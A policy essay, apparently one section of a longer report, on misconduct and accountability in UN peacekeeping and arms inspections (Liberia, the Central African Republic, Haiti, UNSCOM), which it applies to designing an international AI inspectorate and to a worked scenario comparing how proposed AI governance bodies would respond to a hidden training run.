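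The number of reported allegations can rise even when abuse falls. Suppose peacekeepers commit 1,000 abuses in a year and victims report 5% of them, producing 50 allegations. If a reform cuts abuses by 40%, to 600, but victims now trust the UN enough to report 15% of them, allegations will rise by 80%, to 90.

### A household survey in Monrovia

Bernd Beber, Michael Gilligan, Jenny Guardado and Sabrina Karim avoided this problem by surveying a random sample of women instead of waiting for complaints. For *Peacekeeping, Compliance with International Norms, and Transactional Sex in Monrovia, Liberia* (2016), they used satellite images and GPS to choose 1,381 households in the Liberian capital, and randomly sampled 475 women aged 18 to 30. Each woman answered questions about her sexual history privately on an iPod instead of telling an interviewer.

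More than half of the women surveyed in Monrovia had exchanged sex for money, gifts or favours, and over three-quarters of those had done so with UN personnel. Blattman (2015), in *38% of women in Monrovia report being paid for sex*, puts the share who had done so with UN personnel at 38% of all the women surveyed. That would be about 180 women, compared with 102 allegations across all UN missions in 2024. The survey covers several years of each woman's life, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that complaints capture only a small part of the problem.

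Of the women who gave an age for their first transaction, 58% had been under 18. The first partner was not necessarily a peacekeeper.

The researchers also estimated that each additional UN battalion made a woman significantly more likely to engage in transactional sex for the first time. This effect is harder to establish than how common transactional sex was, because the peacekeepers arrived in 2003, the same year that Liberia's civil war ended. Peace could have changed the city's sex trade even without the UN. Beber, Gilligan and colleagues call their evidence of causation "some but not definitive". Blattman adds that the survey does not show how often aid workers or other foreign soldiers bought sex.

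### Children in the Central African Republic

In late 2013 France sent soldiers to the Central African Republic, where rival militias were killing civilians. The Security Council had authorised the force, but France commanded it. Some of the soldiers worked at the airport in Bangui, the capital, beside a camp for people who had fled the fighting.

In May and June 2014 a UN human rights officer and staff of UNICEF, the UN children's agency, interviewed six boys. The boys said soldiers had given them food or money in exchange for sex, and some described rape. They accused mostly French soldiers, but also troops from Chad and Equatorial Guinea.

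An independent panel led by Marie Deschamps, a former judge of Canada's Supreme Court, later examined the UN's response. Its report, *Taking Action on Sexual Exploitation and Abuse by Peacekeepers* (2015), describes a "gross institutional failure". Senior staff in the mission worried about the politics of accusing France and buried the boys' accounts in a broader report. The boys did not get proper care, and nobody looked for other victims. Officials in Geneva and New York passed the documents between offices for months. Many thought the case was France's responsibility because the UN did not command the soldiers. The panel disagreed, because the mission had a mandate to protect civilians and to investigate human rights violations, whoever committed them.

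In July 2014 Anders Kompass, a senior official in the UN's human rights office, gave the interview notes to French diplomats, and French prosecutors opened an inquiry. In April 2015 the UN suspended Kompass for leaking confidential documents, but a UN tribunal lifted the suspension. The panel cleared Kompass of abusing his authority but found that three other senior officials had abused theirs, including the head of the mission and the head of the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), which investigates misconduct.

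The mission's head, Babacar Gaye, had resigned that August at the Secretary-General's request, after new allegations against peacekeepers under UN command. In the French investigation into the alleged abuse of the boys, the UN cited immunity and for months let the officer who had interviewed them answer questions only in writing. In January 2018 French judges dismissed the case without charging any soldier.

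### Cholera in Haiti

Negligence at a UN camp brought cholera to Haiti in October 2010, after at least a century without a recorded outbreak. Shortly before the first cases, soldiers had arrived at the camp from Nepal, where cholera was circulating. The camp was beside a tributary of Haiti's longest river, and its sewage contaminated the water that people downstream drank and washed in. Bacteria from Haitian patients were almost identical to samples from Nepal.

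By 2019 the epidemic had infected about 820,000 people and killed nearly 10,000, according to official figures. The true toll was probably higher, because many people died at home or before health workers began keeping good records.

A UN-appointed panel of scientists concluded in 2011 that human waste had carried a South Asian strain of cholera into the river, but it declined to blame anyone. In 2013 the same scientists said the peacekeepers were the most likely source. Prevention would have cost little. The panel recommended that the UN screen personnel from countries with cholera or give them antibiotics before they travelled, and that it treat sewage at its camps.

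Victims could not get their claims for compensation heard. The UN's status-of-forces agreement with Haiti provided for a commission to hear such claims, but the UN had never set one up in any mission. Lawyers submitted claims for about 5,000 victims in November 2011. In February 2013 the UN called them "not receivable", saying that considering them would involve a review of political and policy matters. The victims sued in New York, but a court dismissed the case in 2015 because the UN is immune from lawsuits unless it waives that immunity. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2016.

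The same month, a leaked report by Philip Alston, a human rights expert appointed by the UN, called the UN's position "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". On 1 December Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, apologised to Haitians for the UN's role without accepting legal liability. The UN announced a $400 million plan for treatment, clean water and help for victims, but by 2020 donors had given only about 5% of the money.

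Immunity protects missions from hostile host governments, but it leaves injured people with no remedy unless the UN provides an alternative to the courts.

### From complaint to punishment

A soldier's own country is the only state that can prosecute him for a crime he commits on a UN mission. Civilian staff, police and military observers are immune only for their official acts. The host state can therefore prosecute them for rape in principle, but the UN decides whether an act was official, and the host's courts may barely function. Their own countries can also try them, but some have no laws covering crimes their citizens commit abroad.

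A woman who says that a peacekeeper paid her for sex and left her pregnant might tell a local organisation, which passes the complaint to the mission's conduct team and then to the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS). If the man is a soldier, the UN notifies his government, which has ten working days to say whether it will investigate. It can send its own officer, work with OIOS, or leave the inquiry to OIOS. Investigators must then identify the man, often from a nickname or a photograph, and obtain a DNA sample.

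OIOS took an average of 13.3 months to complete these investigations in 2025, down from 16.5 the year before. Many soldiers serve for a year or less, so suspects have often gone home by then. OIOS's *Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services on peace operations* (2026) describes two peacekeepers whom DNA tests identified as the fathers of children born from transactional relationships. The UN sent the findings to the relevant government's diplomats in New York. The UN can also bar offenders from future missions.

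The United Nations report on 2025 gives several figures on the outcomes of complaints. The first comes from a review by the UN's Joint Inspection Unit (2025).

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Allegations investigated across the UN and its partners, 2017–2024 | Investigators closed 42% for lack of information, victims or witnesses, or for other reasons |
| Allegations in missions from 2024 or earlier, with national investigations still open | 209, involving 30 states |
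| Substantiated allegations against soldiers and police from 2024 or earlier | 62 with no reported action, involving 26 states |
| Criminal cases that the UN has referred to states since 2008 | 1 conviction from 47 referrals |
| Paternity claims against mission personnel since 2006 | 24 of 779 successful, 512 still pending |

The 47 referrals probably concern mostly civilian staff, police and observers, since the United Nations discusses them alongside a proposed treaty on crimes by officials and experts, so they can't be used to calculate a conviction rate for soldiers. Some governments punish offenders. In 2012, for example, a Pakistani military tribunal in Haiti sentenced two police officers to a year in prison for raping a 14-year-old boy. But so many governments do not report back that nobody can work out what share of substantiated cases end in punishment.

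The chance that an abuser faces punishment is roughly

chance of a report × chance that investigators substantiate it × chance that the state punishes him.

If victims report one abuse in ten, investigators substantiate half of the reports, and governments punish the offenders in half of those cases, an offender has a 2.5% chance of being punished. Longer prison sentences would do little to deter a soldier who faces those odds. Collecting DNA from every soldier before deployment could help more, because it would make it easier to identify the fathers of children conceived through abuse. The UN now asks countries that contribute troops to do this voluntarily.

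### What the reforms have achieved

#### Sending units home

After the panel's report on the Central African Republic, the Security Council adopted Resolution 2272 in March 2016. It endorsed sending whole units home when there is credible evidence of widespread or systemic abuse. It also asked the Secretary-General to replace all of a country's units in a mission if that country failed to investigate allegations, hold offenders to account or report the results.

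In September 2021 the UN sent home about 450 Gabonese peacekeepers from the Central African Republic. At the UN's flat rate, that cost Gabon about $650,000 a month. Sending a whole contingent home puts real pressure on a government and gives commanders a reason to prevent abuse, but it also gives them a reason to hide it, because one honest report could end the whole deployment. No good study shows which effect is larger. The mission still recorded 40 allegations in 2024, though some may have concerned events from years before.

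#### Suspending payments

The UN can also withhold the payment it makes to a country for an individual soldier. A country with 5,000 peacekeepers would lose one five-thousandth of its basic payments, which is too little to change a government's behaviour. The money can go towards helping victims, which may be the stronger reason to withhold it. According to the United Nations, member states again called for this measure in March 2026 for cases where investigators substantiate an allegation.

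#### Vetting

A UN database called ClearCheck lists people who committed sexual misconduct, or who left their jobs during an investigation. By the end of 2025 it contained 699 names linked to sexual exploitation and abuse. Organisations had run more than 695,000 checks, which had stopped 21 people from being rehired. The database may also discourage known offenders from applying, but it cannot identify someone whose victims never complained.

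The UN relies on governments that contribute soldiers to certify that none of them has been convicted of a sexual crime or is under investigation for one. A government that doesn't investigate its soldiers can truthfully certify nearly all of them. In 2007 the UN sent more than 100 Sri Lankan soldiers home from Haiti over sexual exploitation that included children, and an Associated Press investigation a decade later found that none had gone to prison. In July 2026 UN human rights experts wrote to Sri Lanka about its plan to send a new contingent of 1,132 people to Haiti, citing allegations of inadequate screening and a lack of accountability for past abuses (OHCHR, 2026). The contingent would join a force that, like the French one in Bangui, the Security Council authorised but the UN does not command.

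#### Help for victims

The UN created the post of Victims' Rights Advocate in 2017 and placed senior victims' rights officers in four missions. The officers help women pursue paternity claims and find medical or legal support. Some governments now make interim payments while a case continues, according to Global Issues' *Victims need a voice, assistance and justice* (2026), but the advocate still wants more staff and steadier funding.

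Across the UN system, 27% of known victims in 2025 received help, 33% received none, and the UN did not know whether the other 40% had received any. An audit of projects for victims in the Central African Republic found weak oversight and delays. Some women completed vocational training but could not start a business or find work, partly because nobody had properly studied the local market. Support matters to victims whether or not it deters abuse, and it may encourage more of them to report.

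#### Training and coordination

More than 90% of the 466 people surveyed for a recent evaluation thought awareness of the rules had risen since 2017, though this does not show that behaviour has changed.

The UN also appointed a Special Coordinator on sexual exploitation and abuse in 2016. OIOS's *Evaluation of the Office of the Special Coordinator* (2026) credits the office with standardising plans and reporting and with persuading some governments to act. But the office did little to make the UN's response to victims more coherent, and other officials disagreed about what its job was.

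#### More women in missions

*Explaining Sexual Exploitation and Abuse in Peacekeeping Missions* (Sabrina Karim and Kyle Beardsley, 2016) covers missions from 2009 to 2013. Higher proportions of women and of personnel from countries with better records on gender equality were each associated with fewer allegations against military contingents.

The study relies on allegations, so it has the same measurement problem as the UN's annual figures. If women peacekeepers make victims more willing to come forward, allegations would rise and the study would understate the women's effect on abuse. But governments may send more women to safer missions, or to missions where soldiers have less contact with local people, which would lead the study to overstate that effect. Karim and Beardsley do not think recruiting women is enough, and they emphasise the attitudes of all peacekeepers. It would be unfair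 to make women responsible for their male colleagues' conduct.

By 2025, missions had met the UN's targets for women's participation in every category of uniformed personnel except military contingents, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of the recommendations of the Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations* (2025). These contingents make up most uniformed personnel.

### Spying through the Iraq inspections

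In 1991 the Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq concealed parts of its weapons programmes and sometimes moved evidence just before inspectors arrived. UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so it borrowed experts, surveillance flights and listening equipment from governments, especially the United States.

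From 1996, some UNSCOM inspectors carried equipment to intercept the radio communications of Iraqi units that were hiding material. The interception had a legitimate purpose, but these units also protected Saddam Hussein, so the recordings could help anyone who wanted to overthrow or bomb the government. Scott Ritter, an American who led many of the inspections, said that by 1998 the United States had taken over the operation and was withholding much of what it collected from UNSCOM.

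The Washington Post and other newspapers revealed the spying in early 1999, reporting that American agents had worked under cover on inspection teams. According to the Post, American technicians had also, without UNSCOM's knowledge, hidden listening devices in the equipment that relayed pictures from the commission's cameras.

The inspectors had already left Iraq on 16 December 1998, hours before the United States and the United Kingdom began four days of bombing. The targets included the security units as well as suspected weapons sites. Iraq refused to let UNSCOM return.

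Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying for years, and the accusation turned out to be partly true. This made the commission very hard to defend and gave Russia a stronger case for replacing it. The spying was not the only reason the inspections ended, because Iraq had obstructed inspectors from the start. UNSCOM's successor did not send inspectors into Iraq until November 2002, so nobody inspected Iraq's suspected chemical, biological and missile sites for almost four years.

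Hans Blix, who led UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return. An AI inspectorate would need a similar rule, because it would depend on national agencies for help in finding undeclared chips. Even with this rule, a government could send a false or selective tip to get inspectors into a site it wanted to learn about, and then read about the visit in their report.

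### Abuses that AI inspectors might commit

An AI inspectorate should have rules against sexual exploitation, which could happen in any organisation. But its inspectors would work mostly in data centres and offices, and would have less power over desperate people than peacekeepers have. Their access to valuable secrets would create other temptations. The safeguards below are inferences from the UN's experience and arms-control practice.

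| Possible abuse | Safeguard | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Copying model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Inspectors use computers that stay on site and a very slow outgoing data link | The company's own staff could steal the model and blame the inspectors |
| Taking trade secrets | Inspectors see only what they need, and cannot join a competitor for several years | A person can remember an idea |
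| Spying for a government | The inspectorate accepts intelligence but gives none back, and the host examines all equipment | Loyalties are hard to check, and a device may hide a second function |
| Selective reporting | Inspectors of several nationalities sign each report and can attach a dissent | They may all have a reason to keep quiet |
| Taking bribes or yielding to threats | Random assignment, financial checks and repeat inspections by a second team | A host learns the inspectors' names when it issues visas |
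| Causing accidental damage | An insurance fund and an independent claims panel | It may be hard to prove what caused the damage |

#### Theft

Model weights are easier to protect than ideas because they are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A portable drive can hold that, so inspectors should not bring their own storage devices into a data centre or take any out. Sending a terabyte over a link of 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours. If the inspectors' only link carries 10 kilobits a second, sending the weights takes about 25 years, but the inspectors can still send short reports and sensor readings.

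A slow link would not protect a training method that fits on one page. The inspectorate could use on-site software to check the logs and show inspectors only whether the declared work matches the records. But the less inspectors see, the more easily an operator can deceive them, and the software would also need checking.

#### Bribery and selective reporting

Putting five people on an inspection team makes bribery harder only if they act independently. If each independently has a 10% chance of accepting a bribe, the chance that all five accept is 1 in 100,000. But misconduct can spread among colleagues. The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services investigated 57 staff members in the Congo mission over 1,413 irregular medical insurance claims and found that three medical providers had colluded with staff to fabricate claims. A government could also threaten several inspectors at once.

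Repeat inspections would help because they do not depend on the first team's honesty. Suppose the first team visits each site four times a year and a second team repeats a random 10% of those visits. The chance that the second team checks a given site at least once is 34% in a year (1 − 0.9⁴) and 72% over three years. The repeats would cost about $19 million a year under the budget assumed earlier. They would catch a dishonest report only if the evidence was still there, so the second team should arrive within days and have its own access to the sensor records.

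The inspectorate's managers might suppress a finding too, as UN officials did in the Central African Republic. Any two inspectors could have the right to send a finding directly to all member states, with trade secrets removed. The treaty should protect them from dismissal for doing so, even if the finding turns out to be wrong. Otherwise, inspectors might have to choose between staying silent and leaking the finding, as Kompass did.

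#### Immunity and compensation

AI inspectors would need immunity too, but if only the inspectorate's director could waive it, the director might put protecting the organisation first. Independent judges could decide instead, within perhaps 30 days. The treaty could also require each member to make theft and bribery by inspectors anywhere a crime under its own law. As with peacekeepers, a government might still refuse to prosecute its own citizen, especially if it had ordered them to spy. The inspectorate could then stop employing that country's nationals at sensitive sites.

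Companies would want compensation for stolen secrets or damaged equipment. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors who leak confidential information can be punished, but their organisation is not liable for the leak. AI developers might not accept such terms, because a single model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The treaty should create an insurance fund before the first inspection, along with a claims panel that could pay companies from it without a lawsuit. The fund would need a limit on each claim, since one stolen model could be worth more than the inspectorate's annual budget.

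## How would each proposed AI body handle a suspected violation?

Suppose a government is hiding a forbidden training run that will finish in 60 days. If the country depends on imported chips, a coalition of states or rules built into the chips could probably stop the run in time, while a UN body or an inspectorate like the IAEA would probably be too late. If the country is the United States or China, only a deal between the two is likely to produce a prompt response, and even that might not stop the run. The most helpful change would be an automatic penalty for governments that refuse to admit inspectors.

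### The invented case

A country has declared a data centre with 72,000 AI chips. The operator says that 24,000 process customers' queries and the other 48,000 are idle. At about a kilowatt per active chip, the site should draw roughly 24 megawatts, but a meter on its grid connection shows 70. Inspectors ask to visit. The government replies that the extra work is military and refuses to let them in.

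If the 48,000 supposedly idle chips are training one model, they will reach 10²⁶ operations in 60 days. That is the limit for all five designs in this scenario, although the draft coalition treaty's own limit is 10²⁴, which these chips would pass in about 14 hours. Day 0 is the day the run starts and the meter first shows the excess. Staff first rule out a faulty meter, so nobody formally asks for access until day 3.

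The meter reading is suspicious but proves little, because it shows only that the chips are busy, not what they are computing. Cryptocurrency mines also draw a high, steady load, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines in the United States. Their study does not specify what should happen after detection.

### How fast inspectors and governments have moved

On 9 February 1993, the IAEA formally requested access to two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, which gave the same excuse six days later, that the sites were military (IAEA, 1993). The agency's board demanded access 16 days after the request and found North Korea in non-compliance after 51 days. The Security Council adopted its first resolution 91 days after the request, and the resolution only called on North Korea to comply, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General on the Implementation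 of the Agreement* (1993).

Those 91 days don't include the agency's earlier wait of about 70 days before it formally requested a special inspection. At a meeting that began on 30 November 1992, it had first asked for an informal visit, because it thought North Korea would find this easier to accept. If an AI inspectorate waited as long before making a formal request, the hypothetical run would finish first.

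Chemical weapons inspectors have a much faster timetable on paper. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a country gets at least 12 hours' notice. It must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country and let them inside within 108 hours. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop where 28 experts worked through a hypothetical inspection of a chemical plant. In the scenario, the inspectors got inside six days after the request and finished three and a half days later.

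But a state has to request the inspection, and in the convention's first five years none did, even though the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations. Tucker mentions as reasons the need to protect intelligence sources and the fear that the accused state would demand an inspection in return. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states have not requested these inspections when a great power was protecting the suspect.

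A government cannot legally refuse an inspection just by calling a site military. The IAEA told the Security Council in 1993 that putting military equipment on a site did not exempt it from inspection, and offered arrangements to protect real secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to randomly chosen rooms, but the host must then make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way. British officials who ran trial inspections at government sites concluded that even the most sensitive buildings could allow some form of access. At a data centre, inspectors could count the chips and measure the traffic between them without looking at a screen.

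Limited access may not settle the question, though. In Tucker's exercise, the host let the inspectors into five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, all five empty, and kept them out of what looked like a high-security area. In September 1992 North Korea let IAEA officials into one of the suspected waste sites, where they saw what appeared to be a one-storey building with military equipment inside. They later learned from satellite pictures taken during construction that the building had a hidden lower floor.

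The table gives the times used below. Some come from cases described earlier.

| Step | Precedent | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Request to end of inspection | Chemical weapons exercise, 2002 | 9 days |
| Request to refusal | North Korea, 1993 | 6 days |
| Request to finding of non-compliance | North Korea, 1993 | 51 days |
| Referral to first Security Council resolution | North Korea, 1993 | 40 days |
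| Referral to first UN sanctions | Iran, 2006 | 322 days |
| Nuclear test to UN sanctions | North Korea, 2006 | 5 days |
| Complaint to automatic return of sanctions | Iran, 2025 | 30 days |
| New US chip controls to Chinese retaliation | December 2024 | 1 day |

### If the country imports its chips

Suppose first that the data centre is in a middle power that buys all its advanced chips abroad and has no nuclear weapons.

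Staff of a UN body would ask for access on day 3 and, if the government responded as quickly as North Korea did, be refused on day 9. They could report to the Security Council the next day because they would not have to go through a board. If the Council took as long as it did over North Korea in 1993, it would call on day 50 for the government to comply. At the pace of the Iranian case, it would impose sanctions on day 332. The Council can move faster, as it did after North Korea's first nuclear test, but a nuclear explosion is much harder to dispute than readings from an electricity meter.

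The IAEA-style inspectorate would be slower, because its board would judge the case first. The board would find the country non-compliant on day 54, and the Security Council would respond on day 94. Chip-exporting countries could stop deliveries as soon as they saw the board's finding, but the government would then have only six days to reconsider. Its existing chips would also keep running.

The middle power would not be a party to a deal between the United States and China, so the joint secretariat would have no right to enter. The two governments could still threaten to cut off the country's access to chips and cloud services. Governments can restrict trade within days once they decide to, so a joint cut-off by day 20 is plausible, though less likely if the country is a close ally of either government. The two have never policed a third country's data centres together, although both voted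 for sanctions on North Korea for more than a decade.

The coalition treaty has the shortest deadlines. If a member raised its concern on day 3, the suspected government would have to explain by day 8. The Executive Council could vote for a challenge inspection on day 9, and the government would have to admit inspectors by day 10. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* requires operators to switch off chips that the agency cannot adequately check, so if the government refused, the Council might find a violation by day 12 without having to prove that the chips were training a model. That is optimistic, since the IAEA's board took 35 days to get from demanding access to finding non-compliance. At that pace, the coalition's finding would come on day 45, still in time for sanctions or an attack. Israel began bombing Iran the day after the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance in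 June 2025. The coalition could probably stop a middle power's training run, but it might start a war by doing so.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a later version of the coalition treaty. Its Executive Council would start with just the United States and China, and challenge inspections would need consensus. If the Council could not verify compliance, it could disable chips remotely, which would stop the run without an attack. But Scher and colleagues warn that owners could probably get around monitoring devices based on current technology.

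Their version allows for real military secrets by using more automated monitoring at sensitive sites and giving foreign inspectors less physical access. An honest government would have arranged this before the site opened, so other members would have good reason to doubt a government that first called the building military after the meter reading.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the world's AI chips in place would give others little time to stop a country that decided to cheat. If the members destroyed the chips and closed the factories, a cheater might take a decade or more to build what it needed. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips so that people can continue using existing AI, and think strong verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty would be enough.

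If the rules were built into the chips and worked properly, the chips would refuse to start an unapproved run on day 0. The odd meter reading would then mean that the work was permitted, that the chips were too old to have the device, or that someone had defeated it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that an international body oversee production and test perhaps one device in 1,000. If a factory secretly compromised 1,000 devices, the probability of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With 48,000 compromised devices, it would be close to 100%. But factory tests cannot catch tampering that happens after delivery, in a building that inspectors are not allowed to enter.

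Expiring chip permits would provide a second chance to stop the run. Suppose each chip needs a new permit every 30 days, the renewal dates are spread evenly, and renewals stop when the government refuses entry on day 9. The last chip would stop on day 39. By then the chips would have done the equivalent of 24 days of work at full capacity, or 40% of the run. Koopmanschap and Barten find some form of chip licensing in three of the eight proposals they compare, and kill switches in four.

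### If the country is the United States or China

If the same data centre were in the United States or China, the UN body could still report on day 10, but the suspected country could veto any consequence. No member of the IAEA-style board has a veto, so the board could still find a violation on day 54, though it might take longer because many of its members would depend on the suspected country for trade or defence. The Security Council could not act on the finding, because the suspected country could veto action there too.

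The US-China deal is designed for this situation. The secretariat would ask for managed access on day 3. If the suspect refused on day 9, the other government could impose the agreed consequence the next day, such as closing a comparable data centre to the suspect's inspectors or suspending market access. Whether this stopped the run would depend on how much the suspect expected to gain from continuing it.

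The consequence would probably come too late unless the two governments had agreed on it in advance. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a dispute under the New START nuclear treaty, whose joint commission could decide only by consensus. Russia halted inspections in August 2022. The United States formally accused it of non-compliance in January 2023 and revoked Russian inspectors' visas that June. At that pace, the hypothetical run would finish about three months before the first formal accusation.

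The coalition would lose most of its advantage if the suspect were the United States or China. Under the first draft, eight of the Executive Council's 15 members could still rule that a violation had occurred and call for sanctions, but bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war. Under the later version, the suspect could block a challenge inspection of its own site, because inspections need the consent of both the United States and China. Each country would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies to watch the other. Scher and colleagues plan for this by having the coalition's technical body share everything it learns with both countries.

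Rules built into chips would work only if the suspect could not renew its own permits. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a security processor for every device, which would lock if its two processors disagreed. If permits similarly required approval from both Washington and Beijing, either could stop the other's run by withholding approval. But either could also switch off computers that the other's armed forces relied on, so both would probably insist on exempting military sites. That exemption could cover the site in the invented case, which the government says is military.

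| Design | Middle power that imports chips | United States or China |
|---|---|---|
| UN body | Demand on day 50, sanctions about day 332 | Report on day 10, then a veto |
| IAEA-style inspectorate | Finding on day 54, Council response on day 94 | Finding on day 54 at best, then a veto |
| US–China deal | Joint chip cut-off perhaps by day 20 | Agreed consequence about day 10, but the run may continue |
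| Coalition treaty | Finding between days 12 and 45, then sanctions or attack | Finding possible under the first draft, but force too dangerous |
| Rules in chips | Chips stop by day 39 if the devices work | Chips stop only if the suspect cannot renew its own permits |

The coalition treaty and the rules in chips would probably succeed against a middle power but probably fail against a great power. The UN body and the inspectorate would act too late in both cases. Only the US–China deal has a firmer basis for acting against a great power than against a middle power, because both governments would have accepted its inspections and penalties.

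### Changing one condition at a time

#### Sensors already installed

If sensors inside the data centre were already recording the traffic between chips, which is heavier during training, and sending the readings abroad, staff might have good evidence of a training run by day 3. That would help most under the coalition treaty or the US–China deal, where a government could act on the evidence quickly.

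It would help the IAEA-style inspectorate less. The IAEA knew by the summer of 1992 that its findings in North Korea did not match the country's declarations, but its board did not find the country non-compliant until April 1993. The agency spent most of the intervening months asking, waiting and negotiating.

Sensors also need maintenance. In May 1993, North Korea let inspectors in to service the agency's equipment while still refusing to open the two waste sites. This access was useful during the dispute, but in August North Korea delayed the inspectors' visas and let them do only part of their work.

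#### Penalties that start on refusal

If chip deliveries stopped ten days after a refusal, without a vote, the middle power would lose its deliveries on day 19, whichever body was in charge. Under a UN body, a snapback rule like the one for Iran could bring UN sanctions forward from about day 332 to day 40 and prevent a veto from blocking them.

Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can define refusing to cooperate as a violation in itself. The penalty could then begin without proof of what the chips were doing. It also wouldn't require one country to accuse another, which states have avoided doing under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

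An automatic penalty would put growing pressure on the government during the 41 days before the run finished, though it would not switch off the 48,000 chips. The government could end the penalty at any time by letting inspectors in. The effect on a great power would be weaker, because China makes some of its own chips, the United States could not easily be cut off, and many countries might ignore UN sanctions against either one.

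#### A false alarm

If the chips are really running classified weather forecasts for the air force, the slow designs would do little harm, since the UN body and the inspectorate would still be exchanging letters when the truth came out. The fast designs could do a great deal of harm, because the coalition might bomb an innocent site and rules in chips might switch off a military system during a crisis. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any use of chips to enforce rules, which would make a mistake less likely but slow down the response.

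How sure a body needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Let p be the probability that the government is guilty, B the net benefit of acting against a guilty government, and C the harm of acting against an innocent one. Acting is worthwhile if

pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(B + C).

The following numbers are invented. Suspending chip deliveries might have a benefit of 30 if the government is guilty and a harm of 2 if it is innocent, so a body should act once p, the probability of guilt, passes about 6%. An attack might have a benefit of 80 but a harm of 200, so p would have to pass about 71%. A meter reading and a refusal could justify suspending deliveries, but they would be poor grounds for an attack.

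Letting inspectors in is the quickest way to clear an innocent site. IAEA officials visited a second location in North Korea in September 1992, concluded that it had nothing to do with nuclear work, and lost interest in it. The treaty should therefore restore chip deliveries on the day inspectors get in, so that an innocent government has a reason to find an acceptable form of access.

#### A leak by an inspector

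Suppose that on day 12 an inspector who knows the site from earlier visits leaks its floor plan to their own government, and the host finds out. The host would have a real grievance and an excuse to keep everyone out. Its allies on the Security Council or the inspectorate's board could call for an investigation of the leak before any decision on the data centre, and a delay of two or three weeks would push the board's finding past day 60.

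A leak would do less damage to rules built into chips, because the devices would keep working while governments argued. Under the US–China deal, each side expects the other's inspectors to report to their own government, so it would prepare its sites with that in mind. The coalition might suffer most, since a leaked floor plan would help a member plan an attack. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of both the accusing and accused states from the inspection team. The draft coalition treaty instead lets both states approve the inspectors, which would not stop the accuser from placing its own nationals on the team.

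Leaks to the press cause different problems. In Tucker's exercise, someone revealed which country the inspectors were visiting, and television crews arrived at the gate. The host called the inspection frivolous in daily briefings and later demanded compensation for the bad publicity. Repeated denials on television make it harder for a government to back down quietly.

Of the four changes, automatic penalties help most, because only they give the UN body and the IAEA-style inspectorate a real consequence to impose on a middle power before day 60. Sensors are the best addition, because with better evidence fewer innocent governments would face a penalty.

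### Rating the designs

These ratings are judgements based on the invented case and the evidence from peacekeeping and arms control. Each design is rated on the assumption that it works roughly as its supporters describe, without the changes just discussed.

| Design | Usable powers | Resistance to withdrawn consent | Reach over great powers | Independence of staff and money | Control of misconduct |
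|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN body | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| IAEA-style inspectorate | Medium | Weak | Weak | Medium | Medium |
| US–China deal | Medium | Medium | Medium | Weak | Weak |
| Coalition treaty | Medium | Medium | Weak | Medium | Weak |
| Rules in chips | Strong | Strong | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Defenders of a UN body could fairly argue that no other design could bind all 193 member states without asking each to sign, and that the veto is useful when the alternative is a confrontation between nuclear powers. However, neither advantage would give inspectors access to the data centre. The low ratings for money and misconduct reflect the UN's unpaid dues and slow investigations. A new body with its own funding and an independent claims panel could do better.

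Supporters of an IAEA-style inspectorate might call the case unfair because it tests only a government that has already decided to refuse. Most countries let the IAEA in, and routine inspections may deter violations that never become a crisis. An inspectorate could also deserve a higher rating if the limit on training took longer to reach. With 10,000 chips instead of 48,000, the run would take more than nine months, so even the Security Council's response on day 94 would come in time.

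The US–China deal rates poorly on independence, though its supporters would dispute this rating because inspectors from a rival government may not need to be independent to look hard for violations. The deal also rates poorly on misconduct because the same rivalry encourages spying and exaggerated accusations.

Scher and colleagues would probably reject the coalition's weak rating for reach over great powers. They expect the United States and China to lead the coalition, but only once both see superintelligence as a threat to their own survival. A government that believed this would have much less reason to hide a training run. The rating is based on the assumption that leaders think more or less as they do now. The weak rating for misconduct mainly concerns governments, because the first draft lets a member attack before the Executive Council has reviewed that member's evidence.

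The ratings for rules in chips are the least certain, because nobody has built the full system. Aarne and Petrie think states could expand a basic version fairly quickly and, given enough time, make it highly reliable. A sceptic would lower the first two ratings to weak until engineers have tried hard to break the devices and failed. The design needs fewer inspectors than the others, so there are fewer people to bribe or recruit as spies. But whoever controls the permits could misuse them on a much larger scale.
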